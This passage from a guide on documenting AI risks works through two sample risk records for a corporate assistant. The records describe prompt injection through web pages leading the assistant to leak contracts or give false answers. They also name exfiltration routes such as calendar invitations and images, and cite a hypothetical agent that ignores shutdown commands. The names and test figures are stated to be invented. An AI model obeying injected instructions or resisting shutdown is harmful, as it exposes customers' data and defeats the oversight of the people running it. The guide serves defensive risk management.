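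These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Leaseurope, a European leasing federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

The example assistant probably isn't high-risk, because it does research and correspondence for account managers. The National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the stand-alone high-risk uses, so a manager who started using the assistant to sort job applications could bring it under the Act without any technical change. A new use should therefore reopen the record, as a new tool does.

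The Act's requirement to judge the system as a whole is worth adopting voluntarily. Risks that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable total, which separate records don't show. The company should add a short decision on the assistant's overall risk that lists every open record for it.

### A record for web retrieval

The two records below apply these fields to the example assistant, using MATRA's scale. The names, dates, test results and model (Model M) are invented. The company has already blocked outside email and added the other web controls proposed earlier.

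| Field | Record WEB-1 |
|---|---|
| **Scenario** | A stranger publishes a page containing instructions. The assistant reads it during an account manager's research, follows the instructions and leaks contract details or gives a false answer. |
| **Assets** | Customer contracts, price lists and the accuracy of the assistant's answers |
| **Attacker and access** | Anyone who can put text on a public page. They need no account, and they can copy a working injection. |
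| **System covered** | All four tools, Model M version 4.1, platform settings of 1 December 2026 |
| **Not covered** | Contract details in search queries (WEB-2) and instructions in suppliers' files (DOC-2) |
| **Controls and proof** | **Outside email blocked:** 60 attempts, including aliases, forwarding rules and mixed mailing lists; none got out. **Page fetch limited to the assistant's own search results, five pages a session:** 40 attempts to break the limit; all refused. **Private addresses refused after redirects:** 25 attempts; all refused. **Outside images blocked in the chat window:** 15 formats; none loaded. |
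| **If a control breaks** | Email and page fetch stop working. The image rule fails open, so an automatic test checks it every day. |
| **Rating before controls** | Likelihood High, impact High: Very High (9) |
| **Rating after controls** | Likelihood High, impact Low: Moderate (3) |
| **Method** | MATRA. The reviewer deleted routes that no longer exist and gave no credit for the model's resistance. |
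| **Test evidence** | On 2 December 2026, testers who knew the controls ran 24 attacks ten times each. The assistant tried to obey in 18 of 240 runs (7.5%). No contract text left the company. |
| **Uncertainty** | The number of attempts a year is unknown. An attacker with many pages in the results could learn up to about five characters a session. If a manager acts on a false answer, the impact could be Moderate and the risk High (6). |
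| **Owner** | Iain Boyd, tool platform manager |
| **Accepted by** | Ruth Kessel, sales director, 4 December 2026 |
| **Expires** | 4 March 2027 |
| **Reopens if** | The model, tools, data sources, permissions, address rules or use of the assistant change, or somebody gets past a control |
| **Monitoring** | An alert after three blocked calls in one session, and a weekly review of all blocked calls |
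| **Fallback** | Boyd withdraws the credentials for both web tools. Account managers use an ordinary browser. |

The likelihood stays High because the attacker can keep trying. The risk falls only because the four controls lower the impact, so the record is only as reliable as the tests of those controls.

The fallback works without the assistant's cooperation. OWASP describes a hypothetical trading agent that ignores shutdown commands, so staff have to disconnect it from the network. Withdrawing credentials at the tool platform avoids that problem, because a model can't use a tool that the platform won't run. The fallback has to remove both web tools, since search extracts can carry a stranger's instructions even when page fetch is off.

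### A record for internal search

| Field | Record DOC-1 |
|---|---|
| **Scenario** | The document search shows an employee a contract they may not read, because the file is shared too widely or the index holds an old permission. |
| **Assets** | Customer contracts and price lists |
| **Attacker and access** | None needed. A curious employee with ordinary access could also do it on purpose. |
| **System covered** | Document search and email to colleagues, Model M version 4.1, index settings of 1 December 2026 |
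| **Not covered** | Personnel and finance files, which have their own records |
| **Controls and proof** | **Search removes forbidden passages before the model reads them:** test users in four roles ran 240 searches; no forbidden passage came back. **The index updates permissions daily:** a file disappeared 21 hours after a user lost access, and 26 hours after a group change. **Corrected folder permissions:** the sales team checked all 400 contract folders and fixed nine. **Emails to colleagues contain links instead of contract text:** 30 test emails; none contained any. |
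| **If a control breaks** | Search returns an error if it can't check permissions. If the daily update fails, old permissions stay in force. |
| **Rating before controls** | Likelihood High, impact Moderate: High (6) |
| **Rating after controls** | Likelihood Moderate, impact Moderate: Moderate (4) |
| **Method** | MATRA's risk table, with NIST's frequency bands for accidents |
| **Evidence for likelihood** | About 40 account managers change teams each year. If one in ten searches for an old customer before the index updates, the company should expect four disclosures a year. |
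| **Uncertainty** | The one-in-ten figure is a guess. A random check of 300 of the drive's 5,000 other folders found no overshared contracts, but up to 50 such folders could still exist. More than ten disclosures a year would make the risk High (6). |
| **Owner** | Joan Pike, head of document systems |
| **Accepted by** | Ruth Kessel, sales director, 4 December 2026, on condition that Pike's team checks the remaining folders by 30 April 2027 |
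| **Expires** | 4 June 2027 |
| **Reopens if** | The company adds a data source, changes a permission group or the index schedule, gives the assistant a new way to share text, or finds an overshared contract |
| **Monitoring** | An alert if the daily update fails, and a monthly comparison of search logs with recent job changes |
| **Fallback** | Pike removes the contract folders from the index. Account managers open contracts on the shared drive. |

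The 50-folder figure comes from the rule of three, which gives 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, and 1% of 5,000 is 50. The calculation gives Kessel a reason to set the condition, because checking the remaining folders would replace the largest unknown in the record with a count.

Before controls, the impact is lower than in WEB-1 because the contract stays inside the company, where employees have a duty to keep it confidential. That reasoning would fail if contractors or a competitor's former staff could use the assistant, so the reviewer should confirm who has accounts.

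### Who can accept each risk

The person who accepts a risk should bear the loss, have the authority to stop the assistant, and not depend on its launch for their success. Kessel is a suitable person to accept WEB-1 because a leaked contract or a wrong answer to a customer would hurt her department. Boyd understands the controls better, but he can't decide how much a customer relationship is worth. The manager leading the assistant's launch shouldn't accept the risk, since refusing it would delay their project.

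Kessel can accept DOC-1 only for contracts and price lists. The same search can reach personnel and finance files, which she has no authority over. The heads of those departments have to accept the risk to their own records or ask for their folders to be left out of the index. A single signature for "internal search" would hide this division of authority, and it would probably come from whoever asked for the tool.

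A simple rule is to let a department head accept risks up to Moderate, send High risks to the chief executive, and require more controls for anything Very High. Both records are borderline because the risk in each could be High. A cautious company would send them to the chief executive. The alternative is to let Kessel accept them for a short period, as here, with a task to reduce the uncertainty before each record expires.

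If the company has promised Norvane Foods that it will keep the contract confidential, it is still bound by that promise even if the chief executive accepts the risk. WEB-1 also departs from the six agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That may be reasonable, but the person accepting the risk should know about the departure, and the overall decision should include the reason for it.

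### Why changes reopen a record

A rating describes one configuration. A small change can make it wrong overnight, even if every control in the record still works.

| Change | Effect on WEB-1 | Effect on DOC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Model M 4.1 replaced by a newer version** | The 7.5% no longer applies. The new model may also write links or images in a format nobody has tested. | Small, because the search removes forbidden passages before the model sees them. The email tests need repeating. |
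| **A calendar tool added** | An invitation to an outside address could carry contract text past the email block, returning the risk to Very High (9). | Invitations to colleagues could contain text instead of links. |
| **Customer support tickets added to the index** | More private data is within reach if an exit opens. | The index needs the ticket system's permissions, and another department has to accept the risk to its data. |
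| **Account managers allowed to open every region's contracts** | One successful theft could expose far more contracts. | The tests with four roles no longer match who may read what. |

The calendar tool is the easiest of these to overlook because people rarely think of an invitation as a way to send documents. A team that checked only whether the email block still worked would find nothing wrong.

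OWASP recommends reassessment after major changes to the architecture or the threats, and at scheduled reviews. Its examples of architectural changes include new agents, tools, models, memory stores and outside integrations, but not wider permissions for existing tools. Wider permissions should also trigger reassessment, because an administrator can grant them in seconds without involving the team that maintains the assistant.

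The tool platform can enforce part of this automatically. When Kessel accepts the record, the platform stores a fingerprint of the model version, tool list, index sources and permission groups. If the settings stop matching the fingerprint, the platform alerts the owner and switches off the affected tools until somebody reviews the change. This works only if the company can pin the model version. If the provider can replace the model without changing its name, the record must expire sooner and the tests must run on a schedule.

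Some changes need only a short review, which is more likely to get done than one that takes a month. For a new model, the testers can rerun the 24 attacks, spend a day adapting them, and add the results to the existing record. If the controls hold and the rating is the same, Kessel only has to confirm her decision.

The expiry date covers changes that nobody notices, including new attack techniques and gradual shifts in how people use the assistant. WEB-1 lasts three months because models and attacks are changing quickly. DOC-1 lasts six months because most of its risk comes from the company's own files. If a record expires without a decision, the fallback should take effect automatically. Otherwise, a busy manager can ignore the date indefinitely.

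### Telling users about the remaining risk

Account managers need only the parts of the record that depend on them. In early 2026 OpenAI announced "Elevated Risk" labels for some features that carry extra security risk, such as those with network access. Such a label warns users about a risk, but they also need to know what to do about it.

OpenClaw's advice is more practical in this respect. OpenClaw advises users to avoid smaller models for agents with tools, and to limit the agent's tools and file access if they must use one. It also says that smaller models are usually fine for a chat-only assistant with no tools that reads only trusted text, so users can see when the warning doesn't apply.

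For WEB-1, a useful notice beside any answer based on web pages would read, "Check a second source before changing a customer's terms." This addresses the false answers that the technical controls can't prevent. For DOC-1, the notice could include a request that employees report any document they didn't expect to see, with a button for doing so. Each report would also improve the estimate of four disclosures a year.

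Neither notice transfers the risk to the employee. An account manager who clicks "I understand" hasn't seen the test results and can't change the controls, so the company shouldn't treat the click as accepting the risk. It also shouldn't record the notice as a control without checking whether people follow it.
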